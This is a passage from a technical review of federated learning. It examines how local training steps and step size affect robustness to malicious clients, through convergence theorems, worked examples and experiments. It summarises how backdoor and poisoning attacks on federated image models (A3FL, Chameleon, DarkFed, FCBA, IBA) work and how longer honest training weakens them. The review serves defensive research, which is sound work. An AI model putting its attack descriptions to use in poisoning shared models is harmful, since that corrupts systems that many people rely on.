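The noise term grows in proportion to K because random errors in different steps partly cancel. The heterogeneity term grows in proportion to K² because a client's data move its model in much the same direction at every step. If all clients have the same data, a tighter bound of (K − 1)γ²σ² applies.

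In the first example, where σ² and ζ² are both 1, the general bound on the variance is 0.09 for one step, 1.65 for five and 24.6 for 20, while the actual variances are 0.02, 0.20 and 0.82. The bound is far too high at 20 steps because it keeps growing, whereas the clients slow down as they approach their optima. It helps show what can go wrong with long training, but it is a poor basis for choosing a clipping threshold.

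If the step size is γ₀/K, where γ₀ is the step size for a single step, the bound becomes

3γ₀²σ²/K + 6γ₀²ζ².

The noise term now shrinks with K and the heterogeneity term stays constant. With γ₀ = 0.1, the bound falls from 0.090 to 0.066 and then 0.062. The actual variances also fell, from 0.020 to 0.011 and then 0.010. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) assumes a limit G on the size of gradients and shows that the expected distance between two clients' models is then at most 4γKG. This bound also stays constant if the step size is proportional to 1/K.

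The bound of Gorbunov and colleagues requires one value of ζ² to cover every model x. Patel and colleagues point out that, for quadratic losses, it can hold only if all clients have the same curvature. The example with curvatures 1 and 4 therefore violates the bound. Each client's gradient lies 0.8 from the mean gradient at x = 0.8, 2 at x = 0 and 17 at x = −10, so no single limit holds for every x.

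Their newer bound has the same form up to constant factors, γ²K² times a measure of heterogeneity plus γ²Kσ², but it includes only the heterogeneity at models that the average of the clients passes through during training. It therefore covers clients with different curvatures. A step size proportional to 1/K affects both terms as before, provided that the heterogeneity at those models does not grow.

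### Measurements without an attack

Experiments on neural networks support the idea that very long local training can lower accuracy, but the point where the decline begins varies between experiments. In an early test, Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10, 20, 40 and 80 local epochs. Ten clients took part in all 50 rounds, with batches of 64, a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. A client with 5,000 images would take about 780 steps per round at 10 epochs and 6,240 at 80.

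When each client held images from only two of the ten classes, accuracy fell markedly at 80 epochs. Federated averaging did best with 20 epochs when clients held one or two classes, and with 10 when they held three classes or a less skewed Dirichlet mix. Because the number of rounds was fixed, the runs with 80 epochs used eight times as much computation as those with 10, yet they lost accuracy. The experiment can't show whether fewer than 10 epochs would have been better.

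*Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (Taiwo, Nişan and colleagues, 2026) tested a lower range. The researchers trained a network for 100 rounds to recognise 25 malware families from images of the program files, with five of 50 clients active per round. The table gives accuracy in per cent with its standard deviation. A lower Dirichlet parameter means clients' data differ more.

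| Local epochs | Data shuffled across clients | Dirichlet parameter 0.1 | Dirichlet parameter 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 ± 0.2 | 81.6 ± 13.0 | 40.0 ± 10.4 |
| 3 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 9.0 | 47.6 ± 23.0 |
| 5 | 99.2 ± 0.1 | 88.9 ± 6.8 | 51.6 ± 16.6 |
| 7 | 98.9 ± 0.1 | 90.1 ± 5.1 | 32.8 ± 14.3 |
| 9 | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 87.3 ± 9.8 | 37.1 ± 5.3 |
| 11 | 98.9 ± 0.3 | 85.5 ± 12.0 | 31.1 ± 12.4 |

On shuffled data, the number of epochs barely affects accuracy. On divided data, accuracy rises and then falls as epochs increase, and it peaks earlier when the clients differ more (at five epochs rather than seven). Taiwo and colleagues attribute the decline to clients overfitting their own skewed data. The standard deviations are so large that the positions of these peaks may well be due to chance. The contrast between shuffled and divided data is much clearer, and it matches what the theory predicts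 if heterogeneity is the main cause of harmful drift.

Other recent results vary with the training method. *FedFit* (2026), which trains networks with most connections switched off, showed no consistent gain on CIFAR-10 when local epochs rose from 5 to 10 or 20, and accuracy fell in some settings. *FedCCA* (2026), which adapts training to each client's data, became more accurate on CIFAR-100 as local epochs rose from 1 to 15, with 20 clients whose data differed. Every run used 200 rounds, so more local epochs also meant more total training, which may explain some of the gain.

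*LoDAdaC* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the total number of epochs equal. On CIFAR-10, taking 50 local steps between exchanges instead of one cut the communication rounds to a fiftieth and reduced the best accuracy by only about 1%. Unlike in ordinary federated averaging, clients exchange compressed updates without a server and use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Fifty steps is also less than one epoch for a client with 5,000 images and batches of 64, so this small drop in accuracy is compatible with the large one that Li and colleagues saw at 80 epochs.

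Clients training a neural network can drift apart even when training looks stable. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) compared, across clients and rounds, which parts of a network clients use to recognise each class in CIFAR-10. With shuffled data, the parts used by different clients overlapped by about 80%. With very uneven data, each client's parts still overlapped by about 90% from one round to the next, but different clients used different parts. The study did not vary the number of local epochs, but its findings suggest that much of the disagreement between clients with uneven data is systematic, and that averaging over more batches would not remove that part.

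## Choosing the step size so that more local steps help robust aggregation

Two published theorems appear to disagree about whether more local steps help or hurt under attack. Both limit the lasting error, which is the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss that remains however many rounds are run. It would be zero at a perfect solution. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020), the preprint of a 2021 conference paper, limits this error by terms proportional to K, the number of local steps. Allouah and colleagues limit it by the malicious share of clients times (σ²/K + ζ²), which falls as K rises.

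The two theorems conflict because the older proof uses two loose inequalities. The step size does not explain the conflict, since both theorems use step sizes that shrink at least as fast as 1/K.

The papers use some of the same letters for different things:

| Quantity | Symbol here | Allouah and colleagues | Data and Diggavi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local steps per round | K | K | H |
| Rounds | T | T | T/H |
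| All clients, and the malicious ones among them | N, M | n, b | R, εR |
| Clients sampled per round | n | n̂ | K |
| Malicious clients tolerated per round | f | b̂ | up to K/4 |
| Local step size | γ | γ_c | η |
| Variance of one mini-batch gradient | σ² | σ² | σ²/b |
| Heterogeneity | ζ² | ζ² | κ² |
| Robustness coefficient of the rule | κ | κ | none |

### The FedRo algorithm and its assumptions

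Allouah and colleagues analyse FedRo, which is federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the average. Each round has three stages:

1. The server picks n of the N clients at random and sends them the global model.
2. Each honest client takes K steps of size γ and sends its update. A malicious client sends whatever it likes.
3. The server applies the robust rule to the n updates, multiplies the result by a server step size γₛ and adds it to the global model.

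The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Smoothness: between any two models, an honest client's gradient changes by at most L times the distance between them. For a quadratic loss with one parameter, L is the curvature.
- Noise: the variance of each gradient is at most σ² at every model.
- Heterogeneity: the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean is at most ζ² at every model. This excludes the earlier example of clients with curvatures 1 and 4.
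- Robust rule: the rule meets the robustness criterion with coefficient κ, and no sample contains more than f malicious clients.
- Small steps: γ ≤ 1/(16LK) and γ·γₛ ≤ 1/(36LK).

The limit on step size is so strict that, with γₛ = 1, a client with a quadratic loss moves less than 3% of the way to its own optimum in a round, however many local steps it takes.

The assumption about samples requires the server to pick enough clients. If q = M/N is the malicious share, the rule can tolerate the malicious clients in all T rounds with probability p if

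n ≥ ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D + 2, where D = −½ · ln(4q(1 − q)).

With 10% malicious clients, 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the server needs 26 clients per round. With 20% it needs 57.

A sample just above this limit increases the lasting error, because the aggregation rule must then tolerate almost half of the sampled clients being malicious. With 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, Allouah and colleagues sampled 26 per round and set f to 11. The lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), is then 2.75, compared with 0.125 if the server used all 150 clients. Sampling more clients can therefore reduce the lasting error much more than extra local steps can.

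### The theorem

Let Δ₀ be an upper limit on how far the starting loss lies above its minimum, and let r = 1 − (n − f)/(N − M), which is zero if the server uses every client and f equals M. If the assumptions hold, the expected squared gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

5Δ₀ / (T·K·γ·γₛ)

+ (20·L·K·γ·γₛ / n) · (σ²/K + 6rζ²)

+ (10/3)·γ²L²(K − 1)σ² + (40/3)·γ²L²K(K − 1)ζ²

+ 165κ · (σ²/K + 6ζ²).

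| Part of the bound | Source | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| 5Δ₀ / (T·K·γ·γₛ) | Distance left to cover from the starting model | More rounds |
| (20·L·K·γ·γₛ / n) · (σ²/K + 6rζ²) | Random choice of batches and clients | Smaller steps |
| The two terms with γ²L² | Client drift | Smaller steps, or K = 1 |
| 165κ · (σ²/K + 6ζ²) | Malicious clients | Neither more rounds nor smaller steps |

More rounds alone remove only the starting distance. To remove the sampling and drift terms as well, the operator must also reduce the step size as the planned number of rounds grows. For γₛ = 1, Allouah and colleagues propose the smallest of three values:

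- 1/(36LK)
- (1/2K) · √(nΔ₀ / (LT(σ²/K + 6rζ²)))
- ∛(3Δ₀ / (2K(K − 1)TL²(σ² + 4Kζ²)))

The main text of their paper puts 3Δ₀ outside the cube root, but the proof uses the version given here. In long runs, the square-root value is the smallest. It falls as 1/K if heterogeneity dominates but only as 1/√K if noise dominates, so scaling the step size by 1/K is the cautious choice.

With this step size, the starting and sampling terms shrink as 1/√T in long runs, and the drift terms shrink at least as fast as T^(−2/3). The error due to malicious clients does not vanish as T grows. For a rule such as the trimmed mean, κ is of order f/n when f is well below half the sample, so this remaining error is of order (f/n)(σ²/K + ζ²).

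The step size cancels out of this last part. The proof first bounds the variance of honest updates by 3Kγ²σ² + 18K²γ²ζ², which has the same form as the drift bound in the previous section. The robustness criterion then bounds the squared error of the rule by κ times this variance. K steps of size γ with average gradient g produce an update of Kγ·g, so the proof divides the squared error by (Kγ)² to compare the error with a gradient. The result is 3κ(σ²/K + 6ζ²), and other inequalities in the proof contribute a factor of 55.

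The theorem covers only untargeted damage. A backdoor can leave the honest loss and its gradient almost unchanged, so the theorem does not explain the backdoor results that Lachnit and Karame obtained without reducing the step size.

### How much more local steps can save

Extra local steps reduce σ²/K but leave ζ² unchanged, so the gain depends on which of the two is larger. The table gives σ²/K + ζ²:

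| Local steps K | Mostly noise (σ² = 10, ζ² = 1) | Mostly heterogeneity (σ² = 1, ζ² = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 10.01 |

Both systems are equally exposed at one local step. Taking 100 steps reduces exposure by 90% in the system where noise dominates, but by only 9% in the one where heterogeneity does. Most of the gain comes early because noise and heterogeneity contribute equally at K = σ²/ζ², which is ten steps for the noisy system. In the heterogeneous system, heterogeneity already contributes more than noise at one step.

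The full theorem gives a smaller reduction because it weights heterogeneity six times as heavily as the simple formula does. For the noisy system, σ²/K + 6ζ² falls from 16 to 7 and then to 6.1, a total reduction of 62% instead of 90%. The factor of six may only reflect loose inequalities, so the true reduction could be closer to 90%.

An operator can use a few trusted clients to estimate which case applies. If each of them computes several gradients at the same model from different batches, the variation within a client measures the noise, and the differences between the clients' averages mostly measure heterogeneity.

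### Where the two proofs part

Data and Diggavi also have clients take K local steps, with a step size of 1/(8LK). Their server uses a filter that gives less weight to updates lying far out in directions where the updates vary too much. It tolerates up to a quarter of malicious clients in a sample. For a model with d parameters, the lasting error is at most of order

Kσ²(1 + d/n) + Kζ²,

if the share of malicious clients is held constant. The factor 1 + d/n can be large, for example about 1,000 for a million parameters and 1,000 sampled clients.

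The two proofs treat gradient noise differently. Over one round, a client adds up K noisy gradients. Data and Diggavi bound the variance of the sum by K²σ², which allows for the errors in all K steps pointing the same way. Allouah and colleagues use the fact that each new batch error has mean zero regardless of the earlier steps, so the errors partly cancel and the variance grows only in proportion to Kσ². For ten steps, K²σ² is 100σ² and Kσ² is 10σ².

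They also differ in how they compare the aggregation error with the clients' progress. In each round, the clients take K local steps and the server makes one such error. Data and Diggavi compare the whole error with the progress of the last local step and then average over all K steps, which divides the squared error by K. Allouah and colleagues compare it with the progress of the whole round, which divides the squared error by K².

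| | Noise in the sum of K gradients | Heterogeneity in the sum | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Diggavi | K²σ² | K²ζ² | K | Kσ² + Kζ² |
| Allouah and colleagues | Kσ² | K²ζ² | K² | σ²/K + ζ² |

The table leaves out constants, the factor 1 + d/n and the share of malicious clients. Changing only one of the two inequalities in the older proof would make the noise term independent of K, while changing both makes it fall as K grows. The heterogeneity term depends only on how the proof counts progress, so Data and Diggavi's bound still grows with K when clients compute exact gradients from all their data.

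The papers also measure heterogeneity differently. Data and Diggavi require every client's gradient to lie within ζ of the mean, while Allouah and colleagues limit only the average squared distance. If one of 100 honest clients has a gradient at a squared distance of 100 from the mean and the other gradients are very close to it, ζ² is about 100 under Data and Diggavi's definition and about 1 under Allouah and colleagues' definition.

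The true error may not grow with K even if an upper bound on it does, because the bound may be far from tight. Two signs suggest that this is true of Data and Diggavi's bound. First, part of it grows with K even if no client is malicious. Second, a client can process ten times as many examples by using batches ten times as large or by taking ten times as many steps, but larger batches divide the bound's noise term by ten, while more steps multiply it by ten. In FedRo's theorem, either change divides the noise term by ten.

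A lower bound gives better evidence on the true error. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work for a bound of order (M/N)(σ²/K + ζ²) for algorithms that ignore which client sent which update. The original proof covers noise at one local step, but they state that it extends easily to several. If it does, FedRo's error depends on K in the same way as the lower bound, provided the server samples enough clients.

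The one-parameter model from the previous section shows the same trend. Suppose that σ² and ζ² are 1, and that in every round the attacker causes the largest error the robustness criterion allows, always in the same direction. The global model then settles where the honest mean update cancels that error. With a step size of 0.1/K, the squared gradient there is 2.00κ for one local step, 1.20κ for five and 1.05κ for 20, almost exactly κ(σ²/K + ζ²). But FedRo's theorem has very loose constants and allows 1,155κ for one step, so it is useful for predicting the direction of a change but not accuracy.

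### What happens if the step size stays fixed

When clients have different curvatures, the step size determines whether extra local steps help. Suppose half of the honest clients have curvature 1 and optimum 0, and the other half have curvature 4 and optimum 1. Gradient noise has σ² = 10, and the robust rule has κ = 0.1, the lowest possible value with one malicious client in twelve. The attacker again causes the largest error that the criterion allows, in the more harmful direction. The table gives the squared gradient at the point where the model settles, ignoring random movement around it.

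| Local steps K | Step size 0.1, no attack | Step size 0.1, attack | Step size 0.1/K, no attack | Step size 0.1/K, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.21 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.70 | 0.003 | 0.23 |

With a fixed step size, the error under attack is slightly lower with five local steps than with one, because the reduction in noise outweighs the drift, but it is higher with 20 steps than with one. With a step size of 0.1/K, the error under attack is 81% lower with 20 steps than with one. These step sizes are still larger than the theorem allows, and the clients violate its heterogeneity assumption, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not test the theorem.

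Small steps are slow, though. Without an attack, 20 steps of size 0.005 close 21% of the remaining distance in a round, compared with 94% for 20 steps of size 0.1. If the server multiplies the aggregated update by γₛ = 4, the small steps close 86% of the distance per round. The model still settles at the same point, because the server enlarges the honest mean and the attacker's error equally. Within its limits, FedRo's theorem also allows a larger server step to compensate for a smaller local one, since the drift terms contain γ but not γₛ. However, a larger server step amplifies random variation between rounds and does more damage in any round where malicious clients exceed the rule's tolerance.

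Another option is to start with large local steps and reduce them later. In this model, the parameter's final value depends on the final step size, so early drift does no lasting harm if enough rounds remain.

### The FedRo experiment

Allouah and colleagues tested the prediction by raising K from 5 to 35 with a step size of 1/K. They trained small image networks on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST and on CIFAR-10, each with 150 clients. The server sampled 26 clients per round on FEMNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10. It combined the trimmed mean with the mixing step from *Fixing by Mixing*.

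The malicious clients used four attacks: sign flipping, A Little Is Enough, mimic and the attack from *Fall of Empires*, which sends updates that point in the opposite direction to the mean of the honest clients' updates.

Accuracy against the stronger attacks rose with K on both datasets. Allouah and colleagues only plot the accuracies, so the direction is clearer than the size of the gain. The noise term σ²/K falls to a seventh of its value as K rises from 5 to 35 local steps. The gain should be larger on CIFAR-10, where images are spread uniformly across clients, than on FEMNIST, where clients hold different data.

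This experiment holds γ·K constant but not computation, so clients computing 35 steps do seven times as much work as those computing five. Some of the higher accuracy could come from that extra work instead of better resistance to attack. Every run also used a scaled step size, so the results don't show what happens when an operator raises K without lowering the step size. A step size of 1/K meets the theorem's limit only if L is at most 1/36 (with γₛ = 1), which is unlikely for a neural network, so the experiment suggests that the benefit extends beyond the conditions of the proof.

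The main text gives 30 malicious clients on FEMNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, while the appendix lists only 30. With 30 malicious clients among 150, the theorem requires the server to sample 57 clients per round over 500 rounds, but it sampled 26. If the rule tolerated 11 malicious clients per round, as in the preceding experiment, the chance of sampling more than 11 at least once in 500 rounds is about 31%. Such a round would not necessarily ruin training under the four attacks, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover the FEMNIST result. The CIFAR-10 experiment meets the sampling condition if there were 15 malicious clients.

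These steps are also hard to convert into epochs because the set-up tables give no batch size. Each CIFAR-10 client holds about 333 images, so 35 steps would be about seven epochs with batches of 64, but only about a tenth of an epoch with batches of one. The result therefore doesn't support any particular E.

### Momentum as another way to reduce noise

A client can also reduce noise by sending a running average of its gradients across rounds, for example 0.9 times the previous average plus 0.1 times the new gradient. If the true gradient hardly changes, the variance of this average settles at σ²/19, about the same reduction as 19 small local steps. This method, called momentum, needs much less computation because the client computes only one gradient per round. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review that earlier researchers added client momentum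 because robust rules alone could not reach arbitrary accuracy.

Momentum of this kind works poorly when clients take part rarely. If the server samples 26 of 150 clients per round, each takes part about once every six rounds, so a client's last ten gradients span almost 60 rounds, and many come from models that the server has long since replaced. If the server samples 1,000 of a million phones per round for 1,000 rounds, a phone takes part once on average and usually has no earlier gradient to use. Allouah and colleagues leave out momentum for this reason. A client that takes K local steps collects all K gradients in a single round, so it doesn't need to store any between rounds.

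Momentum that restarts in every round, as in ordinary local training, makes the update longer but does not average more gradients. It also gives early gradients more weight than late ones, because they continue to move the model in later steps. With a momentum of 0.9 and a constant true gradient, 14 steps reduce relative noise about as much as 12 steps without momentum. An operator who adds this kind of momentum should therefore reduce the step size to keep the update the same length, and should not expect further protection.

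Variance reduction, which corrects noisy gradients with more exact ones computed earlier, has similar difficulties. Molodtsov and colleagues report that it converges only moderately well in deep learning and tends to overfit. Malinovsky and colleagues (2023) combine it with clipping, but their method occasionally requires a round with all clients. Allouah and colleagues note that the method's lasting error is of order ζ²/p, where ζ² is the heterogeneity term and p is the probability of such a round. To keep computation comparable with FedRo's, p must be about one divided by the number of examples per client. With 333 examples per client, this multiplies the heterogeneity term by about 333, ignoring constants.

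Mini-batch training, described in the previous section, reduces noise as much as K small local steps do, without memory or drift. The robustness gain therefore comes from averaging more gradients, and local movement adds nothing to it. Local steps are preferable only if they speed up training enough to justify the drift.

### Limits that more steps cannot remove

The amount of data per client also limits how much additional local steps can help. If a client draws all its batches from the same 333 images, more steps bring its average gradient closer to the gradient over those images, but not to the gradient over all the images it might have collected. The remaining difference between clients acts as heterogeneity, even if they all collect data in the same way.

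Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, derive a limit for this case. They assume that all honest clients draw m examples each from the same distribution. For losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the distance from the best model is at least of order

√(q/m + d/(N·m)),

where q is the malicious share and d the number of parameters. K does not appear. Ten times as much data per client lowers this limit by a factor of about three, while more passes over the same data leave it unchanged. The algorithm that Zhu and colleagues propose allows several local steps, but their basic analysis of how close it comes to the limit uses one step per round.

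A more recent method by Molodtsov and colleagues removes gradient noise from the lasting error in another way. The server holds a small dataset of its own and tests how much each client's gradient would lower the loss on it. In each round, the server ignores gradients that would raise this loss and weights the others according to current and past improvement. With one gradient per client per round and a convex loss on the server's data, noise enters the bound only through the term 6Lγσ². A smaller step size γ can make this term as small as desired, so the method does not need a large K to control noise.

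Molodtsov and colleagues' method also works if only one client is honest, whereas FedRo needs an honest majority. But training may then be very slow, because the starting term in the method's bound is proportional to the number of clients divided by the number of honest ones. With one honest client in 20, the term is 20 times as large as with no malicious clients. The server's data must also resemble the clients' data, and the heterogeneity term does not shrink as the share of malicious clients falls. FedRo's bound is therefore better when attackers are few and the server has no suitable data. Molodtsov and colleagues extend their method to local training and to rounds in which only some clients take part.

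Two results from 2026 could tighten FedRo's bound without changing how it depends on noise. Bareilles and colleagues' sharper coefficients would lower κ for Krum and MultiKrum, but κ would still multiply σ²/K + ζ². Patel and colleagues' narrower measure of heterogeneity would allow clients to have different curvatures, but it is harder to apply under attack because malicious clients can influence which models training passes through.

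## Choosing honest clients' epochs to weaken backdoor attacks

FedRo's guarantee against untargeted damage relies on small local steps, which let longer training average out noise without making honest updates larger. In a study presented at the ACM CCS security conference in 2025, Lachnit and Karame instead weakened backdoor attacks by making honest updates larger relative to malicious ones. They kept the step size fixed and let honest clients train for longer. Raising the number of honest epochs from two to 20 lowered the highest attack success rate by 13 to 62 percentage points, depending on the attack.

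For centralised training, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) observed in *Mithridates* that the success of many backdoor attacks depends heavily on the target model's configuration, and proposed a way to find more resistant training settings. In federated learning, attackers can also choose settings that differ from the honest clients'.

### Two groups pulling on one model

Lachnit and Karame treat all honest clients as one group and all malicious clients as another, each moving the model towards its own optimum. If q is the malicious share and the server takes a plain average, one round changes the global model by

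(1 − q) · Δ_h + q · Δ_m,

where Δ_h and Δ_m are the two groups' updates. Suppose that each group takes one local step and that their gradients have equal length and opposite directions. With 10% malicious clients, the malicious group wins only if its step size is more than nine times the honest one. Extra honest steps lengthen Δ_h and make this harder.

The one-parameter model from earlier sections shows the effect over many rounds. Let x be the strength of the backdoor, with the honest optimum at 0 and the malicious optimum at 1. Both groups have curvature 1 and a step size of 0.01, and q is 10%. During the attack, the model settles at

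x = q·s_m / (q·s_m + (1 − q)·s_h),

where s_h and s_m are the fractions of the distance to their optima that the groups cover in a round.

| Honest steps per round | Backdoor strength, 14 malicious steps | Backdoor strength, 140 malicious steps | Backdoor strength, unlimited malicious steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 140 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

A malicious client gains less and less from training longer, because it cannot move past its own optimum. Honest clients can therefore limit the backdoor's strength to 0.13 by taking 140 steps, however long the attacker trains. This limit assumes the attacker does not multiply its update before sending it.

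Once the attack ends, only the honest clients' updates affect the backdoor. It falls to a tenth of its strength after about 229 honest steps, which takes 17 rounds at 14 steps per round and two rounds at 140. In this model, longer local training weakens the backdoor faster per round but not per step.

Lachnit and Karame calculated the same kind of result for a very small neural network that classifies points in a square. Over 200 rounds, more honest steps raised the network's average loss on the attacker's task, and the benefit of extra malicious epochs levelled off. The backdoor in this calculation is a wrong label for an eighth of the square, and the honest task includes those points with the right label. In a real system, honest clients rarely hold images with the attacker's trigger, so they correct the backdoor only indirectly, as ordinary training changes the parameters it depends on.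 The calculation therefore probably overstates how quickly honest clients would remove a real backdoor.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a successful backdoor disappears after a fixed number of consecutive honest steps, and that any malicious step restarts the count. This supports measuring a backdoor's lifespan in steps, but the trainers take turns updating one model, so there is no averaging. The defence also audits about 10% of steps and penalises the trainers it catches, so its success can't be credited to honest training alone.

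### Raising only the honest epochs

Lachnit and Karame trained the image network ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them sampled per round. Ten per cent of the clients were malicious, and the server used plain averaging. By default, honest clients trained for two epochs with batches of 64, an initial step size of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. After 1,000 rounds of honest training with these settings, the model reached 86.1% clean accuracy. The attack then ran for 200 rounds, followed by 4,000 rounds without it.

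They tested the four most recent suitable attacks from their survey:

- A3FL is the adaptive-trigger attack described earlier.
- Chameleon changes how the model represents images, using a training loss that compares examples with one another.
- DarkFed needs no data from the main task and trains on a substitute dataset.
- FCBA splits a trigger into four parts and trains malicious clients on different combinations of them. It also multiplies malicious updates.

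Some of the attacks were adapted to a common setting. FCBA normally uses 14 malicious clients, one for each combination of trigger parts, but here each active malicious client picked a combination at random. Malicious clients active in the same round also divided FCBA's multiplier among themselves, because full-strength updates from several clients tended to destroy the model.

The table gives the changes, in percentage points, when honest clients' epochs rise from two to 20. The first column compares the attacker's highest success rates across all tested numbers of malicious epochs.

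| Attack | Fall in highest attack success rate | Fall in rate after the attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 13.0 | 15.4 | under 3 |
| Chameleon | 62.2 | 1.7 | under 3 |
| DarkFed | 35.5 | none | under 3 |
| FCBA | 27.3 | 7.8 | up to 6.3 |
| Simple relabelling of images | 70.7 | 1.7 | up to 0.7 |

Backdoor lifespans, counted in rounds, fell to zero for simple relabelling and by more than 91% for all four main attacks. The tenfold increase in steps per round would by itself explain a 90% drop, only slightly less than the drop for the main attacks.

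DarkFed's success rate after the attack never exceeded 10%, the level of random guessing, so training honest clients for more epochs could hardly lower it. The small falls after the attack therefore do not mean that longer training failed. When a backdoor fades anyway, extra epochs help mainly during the attack and in the rounds just after it. A3FL's backdoor lasts longer, so its later success rate could fall further.

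Lachnit and Karame fixed the random seeds to make their runs reproducible, and they give no margin of error for these figures. A difference of two points could easily be due to chance, but falls of 27 to 62 points under three attacks are hard to explain by chance.

### Comparing epochs with other settings

If longer training works by making honest clients move the model further, other settings that increase this movement should also weaken backdoors. Lachnit and Karame tested several of these settings separately. The first row of the table estimates how much further an honest client would move the model in one round if its gradient stayed constant. The estimate assumes 500 images per client and momentum that starts from zero in each round. The other rows give the fall in the highest attack success rate, in percentage points.

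| | Epochs from 2 to 20 | Step size from 0.05 to 0.5 | Batch size from 128 to 32 | Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest movement multiplied by | 19 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| A3FL | 13.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Chameleon | 62.2 | 51.8 | 23.7 | 18.4 |
| DarkFed | 35.5 | 41.3 | 67.3 | 10.3 |
| FCBA | 27.3 | 32.3 | not comparable | 26.8 |

FCBA has no comparable figure for batch size because the model collapsed to 10% clean accuracy at some of the tested sizes. Averaged over the four attacks, the success rate fell by 34 points with more epochs, 32 with larger steps and 15 with higher momentum. This order matches how much each change increased the honest clients' movement, although the results for individual attacks do not follow it closely.

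Movement can't be the whole explanation. Smaller batches lowered A3FL's success rate after the attack by 44.7 points and Chameleon's by 42.2, compared with 15.4 and 1.7 points for extra epochs. Yet cutting the batch size from 128 to 32 only raises the number of steps per round from six to 30, while the extra epochs raise it from 14 to 140. Lachnit and Karame expect the extra gradient noise from small batches to act as regularisation, which discourages the model from relying on narrow patterns. The two experiments also start from different step counts, and the change from six steps to 30 may matter more than later increases.

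An operator can therefore get much of the protection without extra computation. A step size of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05 and made the attacks less successful. Raising momentum to 0.99, however, reduced clean accuracy by up to 24.8 points.

These results also conflict with the advice that follows from FedRo. If an operator raises K from 14 to 140 and divides the step size by ten, honest updates stay about the same length. In the one-parameter model, an attacker that takes 140 steps of the original size then achieves a backdoor strength of 0.39, the same as before the change. The smaller steps still help against untargeted damage, but they remove the extra pull from honest clients that weakens backdoors.

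### A statistically clear but incomplete pattern

Lachnit and Karame also fitted a linear regression to these results to predict attack success from the honest clients' settings. The coefficient for epochs was −0.091 (95% confidence interval −0.123 to −0.059). They normalised the settings first, and the nearly identical standard errors suggest that they divided each setting by its standard deviation. If so, an increase of one standard deviation in the honest clients' epochs would be associated with a fall of about nine percentage points in attack success.

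Epochs and step size (−0.085) had the strongest association with attack success. For lifespan, the coefficient for epochs was −59 rounds, but smaller batches and stronger weight decay (a constant pull of all parameters towards zero) had larger effects. Reducing batch size by one standard deviation was associated with a lifespan 132 rounds shorter.

The regression explains only 19% of the variation in attack success between runs (R² = 0.19). This is unsurprising, because the data combine four attacks with different typical success rates and many malicious settings, none of which are among the predictors. A low R² is compatible with a real average effect, but it makes the coefficient a poor basis for predicting what ten more epochs will do against a particular attack. The experiments also changed only one type of setting at a time, so the regression can't show whether the benefits of more epochs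 and larger steps add up.

### An attack that survives longer training

The IBA attack is an exception, as raising honest clients' epochs from two to 20 lowered its highest success rate by only 4.4 points. After the attack, its success rate fell as epochs rose to five, then rose again with more epochs. Reducing the batch size had a similar effect, and success rates were lowest at a batch size of 64, not 32.

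The attack in *IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) has two phases. First, the malicious client trains a small network to add faint noise to each image so that its local model, which is still clean, gives the attacker's chosen answer. Then it trains the local model to respond to this noise and sends the poisoned update. The client can also confine the poisoning to parameters that honest training rarely changes, so honest clients have little influence on them in any round.

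Noise that fools a clean model is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to cause an error. IBA's success rate therefore reflects both a backdoor, which honest training can remove, and an ordinary weakness of image classifiers. Lachnit and Karame note that the trigger may succeed more than half the time even without a backdoor. This would explain why, at every honest step size they tested, some malicious step size gave IBA a lifespan of 4,000 rounds, the entire period they observed.

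It doesn't explain why success rises again beyond five epochs. Lachnit and Karame suggest that longer local training makes clients overfit their own data, which leaves the model more vulnerable to adversarial noise. In support, they cite *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), which measured how gradually a classifier's prediction changes from one class to another. Classifiers with abrupt changes, or thin boundaries, tended to be less robust. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay had thinner boundaries and performed worse on corrupted images than networks trained with it. Stopping training early gave thicker boundaries when the training data included adversarial examples.

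This makes the explanation plausible, but Yang and colleagues studied centralised training and did not vary local epochs. Clean accuracy in the IBA experiments changed by less than 2% across all tested epoch counts and batch sizes. This suggests no obvious overfitting on ordinary images, but a model can become more vulnerable to adversarial noise while its clean accuracy stays the same.

Client drift could have the same effect. *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021) attributes part of the difficulty of training robust federated models to clients' models drifting apart during local epochs. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) found that reducing local epochs to one improved performance by 0.5%, which it also attributes to reduced drift. This evidence is also indirect, because clients in both studies deliberately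 train on adversarial examples, and the honest clients facing IBA did not.

Two further experiments could separate these explanations. The first would train models for different numbers of epochs without malicious clients, then attack the finished models with adversarial noise. If the attack success rate again rose beyond five epochs, the backdoor could not be the cause. The second would repeat this with shuffled data. Clients would then drift apart much less but could still overfit, so if the success rate still rose, that would favour overfitting as the explanation.

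### The recommended setting

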